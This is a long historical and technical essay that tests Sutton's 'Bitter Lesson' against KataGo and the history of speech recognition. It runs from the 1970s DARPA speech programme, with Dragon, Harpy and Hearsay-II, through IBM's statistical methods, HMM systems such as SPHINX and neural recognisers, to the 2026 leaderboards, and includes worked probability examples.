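AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could do without Go-specific features, but it left open whether they were still useful. David Wu tested this with KataGo, an open-source program that also starts from random play and uses no human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo became stronger than Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. ELF had used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, roughly 50 times as much computation.

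KataGo had two kinds of help that were specific to Go. Its input included liberties, ladders, and areas that a player can no longer lose, and during training its network also learned to predict the final score and who would own each point of the board. Errors in the ownership predictions showed which parts of the board the network had misjudged, information that AlphaZero's network lacked because it learned only whether the game was won or lost.

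Wu measured the value of each technique by leaving it out of a two-day training run:

| Technique left out | Specific to Go? | Loss of Elo points | Extra training time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and score | Yes | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Go features and two small endgame rules | Yes | 161 | 1.55 times |
| Pooling information from the whole board | No | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Varying the depth of search in training games | No | 87 | 1.37 times |
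| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Forcing some exploration and then correcting for it | No | 53 | 1.25 times |

If the effects multiply, the two Go-specific techniques together made training about 2.6 times faster and the four general ones about 3.6 times faster. Wu concludes that AlphaZero succeeds without Go features but is "far from obsoleting them".

Sutton could accept every number in this table. A factor of 2.6 is less than one and a half doublings of computing power, so anyone willing to wait a few years could do without the Go-specific help. The test runs were also short, and they measured how fast a network learns, not how good it can become. Wu himself thinks ownership prediction reflects the more general principle of having a network predict the parts of a result as well as the whole. But these techniques helped KataGo use computation better, whereas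 Sutton says built-in knowledge tends to make programs less able to use it. They also made it possible for people without thousands of GPUs to train a superhuman Go program.

AlphaGo Zero learned many advanced ideas before it learned ladders, which are among the first things human beginners learn. A ladder can cross the whole board, but each convolution combines information only from neighbouring points, so a network that relies on convolution has to pass the information through many layers. KataGo is given whether a ladder works as an input feature.

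KataGo and other self-taught programs can also badly misjudge groups of stones that form a closed ring, a weakness that self-play did not correct. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) led to its discovery, and human players have since used it to beat the programs.

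## The speech-understanding competition of 1971–1976

DARPA sponsored a speech-recognition programme in the 1970s, as Sutton says, and one of its systems, Dragon, used a hidden Markov model (HMM). But Dragon was an early prototype and took no part in the final demonstration in 1976. The winner, Harpy, had dropped Dragon's transition probabilities, relied on a hand-written grammar, and did less computation than its rivals. An earlier comparison, in which Dragon beat a system called Hearsay-I, better fits Sutton's account of statistics and heavy computation beating human knowledge.

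### What the programme asked for

Before the programme began, ARPA (DARPA's name until 1972) asked a group of experts whether they could build a machine that understood continuous speech. One of them, Bill Woods of the company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), recalled the request in Science Applications Inc's *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975). ARPA wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words, any number of speakers, noisy input and immediate responses, all within three years. The experts said this was impossible but that five years might be enough for something easier. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, list the goals that the group set in 1971:

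- The system should accept continuous speech from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room and through a good microphone.
- It should know 1,000 words, with a highly artificial grammar and a narrow task.
- It should make less than 10% semantic error, meaning that it misunderstands fewer than one sentence in ten. Hearing "the" as "a" doesn't count if the system still carries out the right request.
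- It should take no more than a few times as long as the speech itself on a machine that executes 100 million instructions a second. That allows about 300 million instructions for each second of speech.

"Competition" is a loose description of what followed. ARPA paid several groups to work towards the same goals, but the groups chose different tasks, so most of their results are hard to compare.

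Most of the groups relied on human knowledge, and Woods described two experiments that gave a reason to do so. In the first, people tried to read speech from spectrograms, which are pictures of its frequencies over time. They got about 25% of the sounds wrong, even when they could name several candidates for a sound. In the second, they could use a computer to find words that matched a partial reading, and could consider which words made sense together, and they identified 96% of the words. Knowledge of words and meaning resolved most of the ambiguity in the sounds.

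### How a hidden Markov model recognises a word

An HMM for speech works in short slices of time, and each of its unseen states is part of a sound, such as the middle of an "s". The model assumes that each state depends only on the one before it, and, in its simplest form, that each sound depends only on the current state. If $a_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $b_j(y)$ is the probability that state $j$ produces sound $y$, then the probability of a path of states $x_1, \dots, x_T$ together with the sounds $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is

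$$b_{x_1}(y_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} a_{x_{t-1}x_t}\,b_{x_t}(y_t).$$

Suppose a program has to decide between "see" and "knee" after measuring three slices: hiss, hiss, hum. Each word starts with its consonant and ends with "ee". The model stays in the consonant for another slice with probability 0.6, moves on to "ee" with probability 0.4, and then stays there. An "s" produces a hiss with probability 0.8 and a hum with probability 0.2. For "n" and "ee" the figures are 0.1 and 0.9. Each word has two possible paths:

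| Word | Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| see | s, s, ee | 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.8) × (0.4 × 0.9) | 0.138 |
| see | s, ee, ee | 0.8 × (0.4 × 0.1) × (1 × 0.9) | 0.029 |
| knee | n, n, ee | 0.1 × (0.6 × 0.1) × (0.4 × 0.9) | 0.002 |
| knee | n, ee, ee | 0.1 × (0.4 × 0.1) × (1 × 0.9) | 0.004 |

The best path for "see" is about 38 times as probable as the best path for "knee", so the program chooses "see". The path also shows where the "s" ended. To use knowledge of the language, the program multiplies each path's probability by the probability of the word at that point in the sentence. If "knee" were ten times as likely as "see" there, the program would still choose "see", but if "knee" were 50 times as likely, it would choose "knee".

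Both paths for "see" end in the same state, so whatever comes next will multiply their probabilities by the same numbers. The program can therefore keep the more probable path and drop the other. This shortcut, called dynamic programming, finds the best path through a whole sentence with work that grows with the length of the sentence and the number of connections between states, rather than with the number of possible sentences. The largest language that Dragon handled had about $16^n$ sentences of $n$ words, or roughly a trillion sentences of ten words.

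### Dragon against Hearsay-I

James Baker built Dragon as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Baker, 1975) explains how Dragon combined a grammar, a pronouncing dictionary and measurements of sound in one network, then searched every path through it. Hearsay-I, an earlier system from the same university, kept its knowledge of sounds, grammar and meaning in separate modules. One module proposed a word and the others tested it. The program extended its most promising guess first and went back to an earlier one if that failed. For spoken chess moves, the meaning module was a chess program that listed the legal moves.

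Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, reports that Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong on average, against 69% for Hearsay-I, and was about 5 to 10 times slower. Baker gives the results by task for the same 102 sentences:

| Task | Words in vocabulary | Sentences right: Hearsay-I | Sentences right: Dragon | Words right: Hearsay-I | Words right: Dragon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
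| Chess moves | 24 | 32% | 68% | 69% | 94% |
| Medical questions | 66 | 24% | 76% | 49% | 88% |
| Desk calculator | 37 | 22% | 17% | 53% | 63% |
| News requests | 28 | 50% | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Speech analysis | 194 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 84% |

Dragon's lead in whole sentences came entirely from the first two tasks, but it recognised more words in all five. Its complete search was slow. On the speech-analysis task, it needed 174 seconds of processor time for each second of speech, so a five-second sentence took more than 14 minutes.

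This comparison closely matches Sutton's description, because a statistical method that did much more computation beat one that used more human knowledge. But it was not quite a fair test of knowledge, because the experimenters switched off Hearsay-I's component for meaning to match Dragon, which had none. Reddy reports that on chess, a task for which Hearsay-I had been carefully trained, Hearsay-I got only 21% of sentences wrong and used less computation than its average. Dragon got 32% of the chess sentences wrong in Baker's test, though the two figures may come from different recordings.

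Dragon, though a statistical model, also learned very little from data. Baker chose most of its numbers himself. Throughout the dictionary, he set the probability of staying in a state to 0.9 and the probability of moving on to 0.1, and he gave equal probability to all the grammatical routes into a given point in the network. He picked examples of each sound by hand from 50 training sentences, and edited the dictionary and the grammars by hand. Dragon differed from Hearsay-I more in its single network and complete search than in any reliance on data.

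Dragon's mistakes show where it needed more knowledge. Half of its errors on the speech-analysis task involved numbers, because the grammar allowed any number below a billion and Dragon had only the sound to tell them apart. In one sentence, it transcribed a window of "two hundred fifty-six points" as "two hundred six hertz". The original grammar required a window's length to be in points, but Baker lost that restriction when he simplified the grammar to fit the network. He thought that including six copies of the network's number section would restore such distinctions.

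Baker hoped to estimate the probabilities from recorded sentences, as later HMM systems did. He also wanted better models of pronunciation and grammar, and a search that did much less work when the right path was clear. Allen Newell, who had chaired the 1971 group, suggested using Dragon as a benchmark. Because it was so simple, any more complicated system ought to be faster or more accurate to justify the complication. Sutton would probably approve of that test. Harpy's builders aimed to improve on Dragon in both speed and accuracy.

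### How Harpy worked

Bruce Lowerre, another doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, compared the design choices in Hearsay-I and Dragon to find out which ones mattered. His thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), describes the system he built from the results. Like Dragon, Harpy put its knowledge into one network before it heard any speech. A separate program built the network in three steps:

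1. It turned the grammar into a network of words, in which every route from start to finish was a permitted sentence.
2. It replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations.
3. It applied rules for how sounds change where words meet. In "did you", for example, the "d" and "y" often merge into a "j".

According to Erman and colleagues, the network for the 1,011-word task had 15,000 states and took 13 hours to build on a large computer of the time.

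To recognise a sentence, Harpy divided the sound into segments and compared each one with stored templates of speech sounds. A path's score was the sum of how well its states matched the segments. Harpy had no transition probabilities, so the moves between states did not affect the score. But it learned more from data than Dragon had. Lowerre used partly automatic methods to derive the sound templates and the pronunciations from training recordings, and each new speaker recorded about 20 sentences to adapt the templates.

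Harpy saved most of its time through beam search. After each segment, it found the best score so far and dropped every path whose score was worse by more than a fixed margin. The search went quickly when one path was clearly ahead, because few others remained, but when many were close, Harpy kept them all until later sounds separated them. It typically had to match only about 3% of the network's states, or some 450 of 15,000. Like the Type B chess programs, Harpy could discard the right answer, but it decided what to discard using running scores rather than special rules about which sentences looked plausible.

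Without beam search, Harpy might have needed all the computation that ARPA allowed. Baker found that Dragon took about 20.9 seconds of processor time per second of speech, plus 0.067 seconds for each state in the network. With 15,000 states, that is more than 1,000 seconds. At the processor speed implied by Reddy's figures for Dragon, this comes to about 300 million instructions for each second of speech, which was ARPA's limit, while Harpy needed 28 million.

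### The 1976 results

Four systems reached the final comparison. Hearsay-II, also from Carnegie Mellon, extended the approach of Hearsay-I. Its modules worked independently and wrote their guesses on a shared "blackboard", where other modules could test or build on them. In one example, after Hearsay-II recognised "are" at the start of a sentence, its grammar module listed 292 words that could come next, and a comparison with the sound ruled out 277 of them. BBN entered HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), which answered questions about travel plans and budgets, and the System Development Corporation (SDC) entered a data-retrieval system. The research institute SRI built a fifth system, but ran it only with a simulated word recogniser.

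Erman and colleagues reproduce these figures from a 1979 survey:

| System | Speakers | Test sentences | Branching factor | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5 | 184 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 1 | 22 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 3 | 124 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 1 | 54 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

The branching factor is roughly the number of words that the grammar allows next. Hearsay-II has two values because the team tested it with a simple grammar and a more complex one.

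Harpy was the only system that clearly met the goals. It used less than a tenth of the computing budget, but 1976 hardware was so slow that Harpy was still far from practical. According to Kube-Dojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, Harpy took about four minutes to process a three-second sentence, 80 times the length of the speech, at an estimated cost of five dollars.

*Speech understanding systems* (1977), the summary report of the programme's steering committee, credits Harpy with 91% sentence accuracy, which seems to conflict with the 5% error figure. The two figures are consistent if the committee counted a sentence as accurate only when Harpy got every word right. Harpy would then have made a mistake in 9% of sentences but misunderstood only 5%, because some mistakes did not change the meaning of the request.

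The figures for Hearsay-II differ more. Reddy reports a semantic error rate of 16% with the simple grammar, on about 100 sentences from the system's training data. Erman and colleagues report 9% in the comparison above and about 12% in an experiment with 34 sentences. Hearsay-II's builders had assembled the final set of modules only in August 1976 and were still changing the system, so these tests probably used different versions. The samples were also small. The 9% figure represents two mistakes in 22 sentences, which is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 29%. In all the sources, Harpy was more accurate than Hearsay-II and faster, by a factor of 2 to 20 according to Reddy.

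The two other systems had harder tasks. HWIM's grammar allowed about six times as many next words as Harpy's, and neither HWIM nor SDC's system had training sentences from each speaker, so their high error rates don't show that their methods were much worse. HWIM still fits Sutton's argument poorly, because it misunderstood more than half of its test sentences despite doing by far the most computation. It was also more statistical than Hearsay-II, because it combined its modules' scores using Bayes' theorem, calibrated with statistics on each module's performance, and more systematic, because one of its search strategies was guaranteed to find the sentence with the best score.

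### Why Harpy beat Hearsay-II

Harpy and Hearsay-II are the only pair that can be compared directly. They had the same task, vocabulary, grammar and test data, and used the same programs to divide the sound into segments. Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, give three main reasons why Harpy was probably more accurate:

- Harpy was so efficient that it could search a larger part of the possible sentences, and so was less likely to drop the right one too early.
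- It had better rules for how sounds change where words meet.
- Its builders had tested and tuned it much more, partly because each test took less computing time.

The first reason supports Sutton's general view of search, because a simple, systematic search through one network beat a complicated set of modules that tried to choose the most useful step at each moment. But Harpy searched more while computing less, so its victory does not support his statement that the winning methods "did much more computation". Building the network took 13 hours, which a defender could add to Harpy's total, but it was built only once and then used for every sentence in the task.

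The second reason counts against Sutton, because it means Harpy won partly by having more human knowledge than its closest rival. Sutton lists knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract among the special methods that lost, but Harpy had a hand-written grammar and pronunciations made up of phoneme-like units. Even its sound templates used linear prediction, which in effect treats the vocal tract as a simple filter.

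Reddy, who led the work at Carnegie Mellon, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the programme to Sutton's. He called it one of the few cases in AI in which adding knowledge had brought "system speed-up as well as improved accuracy". Reddy had spent years on knowledge-based systems and was hardly neutral, but the results support him for tasks of this kind. A grammar that rules out most words at each point leaves fewer paths to search and fewer chances to choose the wrong word. When Hearsay-II switched to the more complex grammar, which ruled out fewer words, its semantic error rose from 16% to 26% by Reddy's figures.

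### How far a defence can go

The best defence of Sutton is that Harpy owed its central ideas to Dragon. Reddy says that later systems did not use the Markov model, but that two of Dragon's ideas proved very valuable: putting all the knowledge into one network, and delaying decisions until more of the sentence was available. Kube-Dojo reports that Lowerre and Reddy later described these two ideas as the most important intellectual legacy behind Harpy.

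A defender can go further and call Harpy a simplified HMM. If every transition in an HMM has the same weight, only the match between states and sounds matters, which is how Harpy scored its paths. Dragon's transition probabilities had been default values anyway, so Harpy lost little information by dropping them. Erman and colleagues call Harpy's network a "finite-state Markov network". This reading makes Sutton right that an HMM method won, but it undermines the contrast he draws, because the winner relied on human knowledge of grammar and pronunciation and also needed the least computation of any entrant.

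Sutton may also have merged two periods. HMM systems that learned their probabilities from large collections of recordings did come to dominate speech recognition in the 1980s, and a group at IBM was already developing this approach outside the ARPA programme. His account would have been much more accurate if he had written that statistical methods won in the decade after the competition.

Hearsay-II's builders did not foresee that change. Erman and colleagues accepted that Harpy's design was excellent for narrow tasks, but expected it to have trouble with the more complex kinds of knowledge that harder tasks would need. They predicted that researchers would increasingly choose Hearsay-II's approach and that greater computing power would improve it further. They also worried that networks like Harpy's would become too large for more complex languages, though they mentioned that cheaper memory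 and processing might solve this by making larger networks increasingly feasible, an argument similar to Sutton's.

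## Human knowledge in speech recognition from the 1980s to now

As Sutton says in *The Bitter Lesson*, speech recognition came to use less human knowledge and more computation. But the HMM systems of the 1980s and 1990s improved partly because researchers built in more knowledge of speech, and neural networks took more than 20 years to displace them. His phrase "colossal waste" fits some of the earlier work but is unfair to most of it.

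### How IBM replaced grammar with counting

The statistical approach that took over the field came largely from IBM, whose researchers attended ARPA's meetings in the 1970s but did not compete. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) explains that IBM worried computers would soon be fast enough for every customer, and that it had a speech group because somebody suggested speech recognition would use a lot of computing. This motive closely fits Sutton's advice to pursue methods that take advantage of more computation.

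Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, took over the group in 1972. He and his colleagues treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. Given a sound $A$, the recogniser looks for the word sequence

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W P(A \mid W)\,P(W).$$

The acoustic model, $P(A \mid W)$, estimates how likely a sequence of words $W$ is to produce the sound $A$. IBM built it from HMMs. The language model, $P(W)$, estimates how likely someone is to say those words.

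At first the group used sentences from an artificial grammar, which made $P(W)$ easy to calculate. Around 1978 it moved on to real office letters and needed a model of real English. The linguist Stan Petrick had told his colleagues that he would "just make a little grammar", but he never did. They predicted each word from the two before it instead, by counting three-word sequences in a large body of text. Most possible sequences never occur in any given text, and a plain count would give them a probability of zero, so IBM mixed three counts:

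$$P(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) = \lambda_3 f(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) + \lambda_2 f(w_3 \mid w_2) + \lambda_1 f(w_3).$$

Each $f$ is a relative frequency in the text, and the weights $\lambda$ add up to 1. Suppose "signed the lease" never occurs, "lease" follows "the" one time in 1,000, and one word in 20,000 is "lease". With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability is 0 + 0.0003 + 0.000005, or about 0.0003, which is small but still allows the recogniser to choose the word.

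IBM's Tangora system used this method for dictation with a 5,000-word vocabulary. Users had to pause between words and train the system on their own voices. *Real-Time, Isolated-Word, Speech Recognition System for Dictation Transcription* (1984) reports that the system typically got more than 94% of words right.

The group also tried to put grammar back in by using the parts of speech of the preceding words to improve predictions, but this didn't work. More sophisticated models based on decision trees did help, but Jelinek thought the added complexity was not worth it once the internet supplied enormous amounts of text. Both results fit Sutton's account well.

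Jelinek's memory of the 1970s also resembles Sutton's. He calls Dragon "clearly the best" of the ARPA recognisers, although Harpy won the final comparison. He illustrates the ARPA project with sentences from the Resource Management task, which Zue's *From Signals to Symbols to Meaning* places in a DARPA programme of the 1980s. If Jelinek, a leader of the statistical camp, mixed up the two periods, Sutton may have repeated an account that was already circulating.

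### Shared tests and the gains in SPHINX

In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter comparing people who built speech recognisers to mad inventors. Liberman writes in *Fred Jelinek* that the letter drove most American companies and academics out of the field or into very limited problems. When Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986, he needed to convince sceptics, so he had every group train and test on the same recordings and scored the results automatically. Some researchers complained that this made them feel they were back in kindergarten.

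Liberman says these shared tests let a very large number of small improvements accumulate over several decades, "without any major breakthroughs". In Sutton's fourth observation, by contrast, progress comes from a breakthrough by an opposing approach.

SPHINX, which Kai-Fu Lee and others built at Carnegie Mellon, was the best-known HMM system in these tests for recognising people it had not heard before. Its task was Resource Management, a set of questions about naval ships with a vocabulary of 991 words. The HMMs learned from 4,200 sentences by 105 speakers. Lee, Hon and Hwang, in *Recent Progress in the SPHINX Speech Recognition System*, report its word accuracy after each addition:

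| Addition to SPHINX | What it did | Without grammar | With grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | Sorted each slice of sound into 256 types | 25.8% | 58.1% |
| More features | Measured loudness and how the sound was changing | 45.3% | 84.4% |
| Duration | Modelled how long each word usually lasts | 49.6% | 83.8% |
| Function words | Gave 42 words such as "the" and "of" their own sound models | 57.0% | 87.9% |
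| Function phrases | Did the same for 12 phrases such as "of the" | 59.2% | 88.4% |
| Generalised triphones | Modelled each sound according to its neighbours | 72.8% | 94.2% |
| Word boundaries | Extended this to neighbours in the next word | 77.9% | 95.5% |
| Corrective training | Adjusted the models to reduce mistakes on training sentences | 81.9% | 96.2% |

Triphones halved SPHINX's error rate when it used a grammar, from 11.6% to 5.8%. A triphone is a model of one sound between two particular neighbours. The "t" in "two" differs from the "t" in "ten" because speakers are already rounding their lips for the vowel in "two". The idea came from phonetics, but SPHINX had 7,057 triphones and too little speech to train them all, so an automatic procedure merged them into 1,000 groups of similar-sounding triphones. Lee and colleagues used human knowledge more directly for the function words,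 which they picked because people pronounce them unclearly. They also used phonological rules to rewrite the pronunciations of the phrases.

The grammar made an even bigger difference, cutting the finished system's error rate from 18.1% to 3.8%. It only listed which words could follow which, but it worked so well because people had invented the task's language.

Lee and colleagues credited their results to ample training data, a powerful learning method and "knowledge-guided detailed models". Zue likewise found that speech knowledge generally improved HMM systems, even when researchers added it crudely. He thought faster computers had helped only indirectly, by shortening the time between having an idea and testing it.

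As with Stockfish's threat inputs, people chose the distinctions and training determined the numerical values, so the built-in knowledge did not stop SPHINX from using more data. Lee and colleagues found that the best number of triphone groups increased with the amount of training speech. This phonetic knowledge became more useful as the data grew, whereas Sutton expects the benefit of built-in knowledge to plateau.

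Progress continued quickly. *An Overview of the SPHINX-II Speech Recognition System*, by Huang, Alleva and colleagues, reports a 5% error rate on a 5,000-word task, the lowest in DARPA's November 1992 evaluation. Unlike Tangora's users, the speakers did not have to pause between words or train the system.

### The spread to other language processing

Sutton is right that statistical methods gradually spread from speech to the rest of language processing, although IBM's work and DARPA's later tests contributed more to this than the competition of the 1970s. In 1987 Jelinek's group began working on machine translation with almost the same formula it had used for speech. To translate a French sentence $F$, the program searched for the English sentence $E$ with the highest value of $P(F \mid E)\,P(E)$. The group trained the program on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in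 both languages.

A reviewer for a 1988 conference rejected the group's first results, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science." Sutton attributes a very similar complaint to computer-chess researchers. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, the computational linguist Bob Moore recalls that when he heard Jelinek speak in 1984, he was sure Jelinek's approach could not be useful.

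Opinion changed over the following years, as DARPA extended its shared tests to text retrieval, summarisation, translation and other problems. DARPA also joined its speech and language programmes. Price's *Combining Linguistic with Statistical Methods in Automatic Speech Understanding* calls this an "arranged marriage" between two groups that each thought the other unscientific.

Sutton is less accurate when he calls the statistical methods "newer". Liberman describes their success as a return to Shannon's information theory, which was fashionable in the 1950s until Noam Chomsky persuaded linguists that statistical models could not capture grammar.

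### What people supplied to a recogniser around 2000

By 2000 a standard recogniser contained no rules for spotting a "b" in a picture of the sound. People still supplied a good deal:

| Part | What people supplied | What training determined |
|---|---|---|
| Sound features | Frequency bands modelled on human hearing | Little or nothing |
| Sound units | A list of about 50 to 70 speech sounds, each with a few HMM states | What each state sounds like |
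| Groups of triphones | Questions such as "Is the next sound a nasal?" | Which questions to use, and in what order |
| Dictionary | The pronunciation of each word | In some systems, how common each variant is |
| Language model | The decision to look two words back, and a large body of text | The probability of each word |
| Training speech | Recordings with transcripts | – |

The sound features took the most engineering. Every hundredth of a second, the recogniser measured the energy in a set of frequency bands, which were narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, as in the human ear. It then took the logarithms of these energies, transformed them into numbers that were roughly independent of each other, and kept about a dozen, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. *Spatial Speech Perception Systems* (2026) notes that such hand-designed features may keep a recogniser from using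 all the information in the signal.

Fifty sounds give 50³, or 125,000, possible triphones, far too many to train separately. A decision tree used the phonetic questions about neighbouring sounds to split the triphones into groups, and could then place a triphone that had never occurred in the training speech. SPHINX had formed its groups from the data alone, so the questions added phonetic knowledge to that step.

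The transcripts were human examples, as defined in the introduction, and they were scarce. Zue wrote that the importance of shared collections of speech "cannot be overstated". *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the Linguistic Data Consortium began in 1992 because limited access to data was holding research back.

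According to the handbook chapter *Speech Recognition* (2013), recognisers of the HMM era typically got 5–10% of words wrong in dictated newspaper text and 10–30% in spontaneous conversation.

### Neural networks inside HMMs

An HMM recognizer has to compute how well a slice of sound fits each of the HMM's states. Most systems did this with Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell curves. In the late 1980s, Bourlard and Morgan's *A Continuous Speech Recognition System Embedding MLP into HMM* used a neural network instead and kept the rest of the HMM.

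For each slice $x$, the network outputs the probability $P(q \mid x)$ of every state $q$. The HMM needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

$$\frac{p(x \mid q)}{p(x)} = \frac{P(q \mid x)}{P(q)}.$$

$P(q)$ is the state's share of the training speech. The comparison does not depend on $p(x)$, which is the same for every state. Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.6 and "n" a probability of 0.1, and silence makes up 30% of the training speech and "n" 2%. Dividing each probability by the state's share gives scores of 2 for silence and 5 for "n", so "n" fits the sound better.

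Renals, Morgan and colleagues (1994), in *Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition*, tested the method on Resource Management. A recogniser with 69 simple sound models got 11.0% of words wrong, and replacing its Gaussian mixtures with a network cut this to 5.8%. The full recogniser, which used Gaussian mixtures with more than 3,000 models for sounds in context, got 3.8% wrong. Combining its scores with the network's gave the best result, 3.2%. On all three test sets, the full recogniser, with its greater phonetic detail, made fewer errors than the network recogniser, but it used about 35 times as many parameters.

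The network had one hidden layer and about 300,000 weights, and training it took a day or two on a special 16-processor machine. Hinton, Deng and colleagues write in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012) that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of that earlier period could train many layers on large amounts of speech. This strongly supports Sutton, because a general method did not become practical until more computation was available (and algorithms had improved).

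By 2012, groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had trained such networks. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, a network with seven hidden layers cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%. It learned from 309 hours of speech and did as well as a combination of older systems trained on about 2,000 hours.

Sutton's third observation holds here, since some of the engineering was now unnecessary or harmful. In tests on short read sentences, networks had an error rate 1.7 percentage points lower with the energies in the frequency bands than with the full cepstral coefficients. Engineers had added the last transformation, from energies to coefficients, to suit Gaussian mixtures. Correcting for the length of each speaker's vocal tract also helped deep networks less than shallow ones.

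However, the new systems kept much of the old recogniser, including the HMM, the dictionary and the language model. In tests on voice searches, training the network to predict the grouped triphone states rather than simple speech sounds was "crucial". An older HMM recogniser also had to label each slice of the training speech with a state, and a more accurate recogniser produced a better network. Doubling the human-transcribed speech from 24 to 48 hours also raised sentence accuracy on the voice searches from 69.6% to 71.7%, while a moderate increase in untranscribed speech raised it only to 69.8%.

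### Training the whole recogniser at once

In an end-to-end recogniser, a single training process adjusts everything between the sound features and the text. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as now dominant. They build on three designs, each of which removed different hand-made parts.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) has the network label every slice of sound with a letter or a blank. The program merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so "cc–att" becomes "cat". Many labellings give the same text, and training raises their total probability:

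$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to y} \prod_t P(\pi_t \mid x).$$

Here $\pi$ stands for any labelling that reduces to the text $y$. For example, if a recording has two slices and the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first slice and 0.7 in the second, with a blank as the only alternative, then the labellings "aa", "a–" and "–a" have probabilities of 0.42, 0.18 and 0.28. These add up to 0.88, the probability of the text "a".

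CTC needs no dictionary, no list of speech sounds, no phonetic questions and no older recogniser to label the slices. Like an HMM, it assumes that the text comes in the same order as the sound. It also chooses each slice's label independently of the others, so it learns little about which words go together.

An attention model drops both assumptions. An encoder network turns the recording into a series of vectors, and a decoder network writes the text one piece at a time. Before each piece, the decoder computes a weight for every vector and uses their weighted average, so training determines which part of the recording matters. The decoder also uses what it has already written, which makes a separate language model optional. Without a fixed order, nothing forces the decoder to cover the whole recording, and it can skip words or invent them. The third design, the transducer, keeps the fixed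 order but also uses earlier output.

Whisper, OpenAI's 2022 speech recogniser, is an attention model trained on recordings and transcripts already on the internet. It covers about 100 languages without a dictionary or a separate recogniser for each, and its developers did not need to commission a carefully transcribed collection of speech. *A Practitioner's Guide to Building ASR Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Klejch, Lamb and Bell, 2025) describes Whisper and similar models as trained on millions of hours of data. People still wrote many of the transcripts, and Whisper's input is the energy in frequency bands modelled on human hearing.

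### Leading recognisers in 2026

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng et al., 2025) compares 86 speech recognisers, with results updated to March 2026. Cohere Labs Transcribe has the lowest average word error rate on short English recordings, 5.42%, against 7.44% for the best version of Whisper. None of the designs listed for the open models is an HMM hybrid.

The leading models still have some built-in structure. The most accurate open ones generally use a Conformer encoder, which combines attention with convolution and so assumes that neighbouring slices of sound are related. Most also keep the frequency bands. Encoders that learn from the raw sound wave need less hand-made processing, but the best recogniser that uses one ranks only 53rd. This ranking is not a fair test of the bands, because that recogniser covers more than 1,600 languages, while several of the leading models were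 designed mainly for a few.

Dropping the assumption that text follows the same order as the sound improves accuracy but takes more computation. Among models that keep the assumption, the best CTC model ranks 34th and the best transducer ranks tenth, with an error rate of 6.05%. The transducer runs more than six times as fast as Cohere's model on the same hardware.

IBM's separation of sound from language has also partly returned. Six of the top ten recognisers use a large language model as the decoder. These models contain far more knowledge of English than Petrick's small grammar would have contained, but they learned it from huge amounts of text before they were trained on speech.

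HMM hybrids are still used where transcribed speech is scarce. *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary* (2025) notes that they can need far less data and computation, but require expertise and often depend on dictionaries and text collections. Klejch and colleagues built one for Scottish Gaelic that got 12.8% of words wrong, compared with 19.0% for their best adapted version of Whisper. They trained only a small set of weights added to Whisper, and thought retraining the whole model might have worked better.

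The Gaelic result gives little support to the use of phonetic knowledge. Klejch and colleagues had a Gaelic pronunciation dictionary but chose not to use it, and they replaced speech sounds with word fragments chosen by statistics. They also replaced the cepstral coefficients with features that a network had learned from untranscribed speech in many languages, which cut the error rate from 28.4% to 17.7%. The hybrid's main advantage was that its separate language model could learn from all the Gaelic text they could find.

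*Supporting SENCOTEN Language Documentation Efforts with Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports the opposite result for SENĆOŦEN, an Indigenous language of British Columbia. A large pretrained end-to-end model clearly beat a hybrid that used phonetic transcriptions.

### The pace of change and the charge of waste

In 1991 Zue predicted that successful recognisers would depend on understanding how people communicate in speech. He recommended features based on a detailed model of the ear and on the measurements phoneticians use to tell sounds apart. Most developers kept the simpler cepstral coefficients. End-to-end recognisers later succeeded without the understanding Zue thought necessary, so Sutton is right that the field moved away from relying on human knowledge in the long run.

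The change was much slower than his advice suggests. Zue wrote that researchers had first applied HMMs to speech nearly 20 years earlier, but that the method had become widely accepted only in the previous few years. More than 20 years then passed between Bourlard and Morgan's hybrid and the 2012 results. Anyone who dropped the dictionary and the triphones in 1990 would probably have had a worse recogniser for most of that time.

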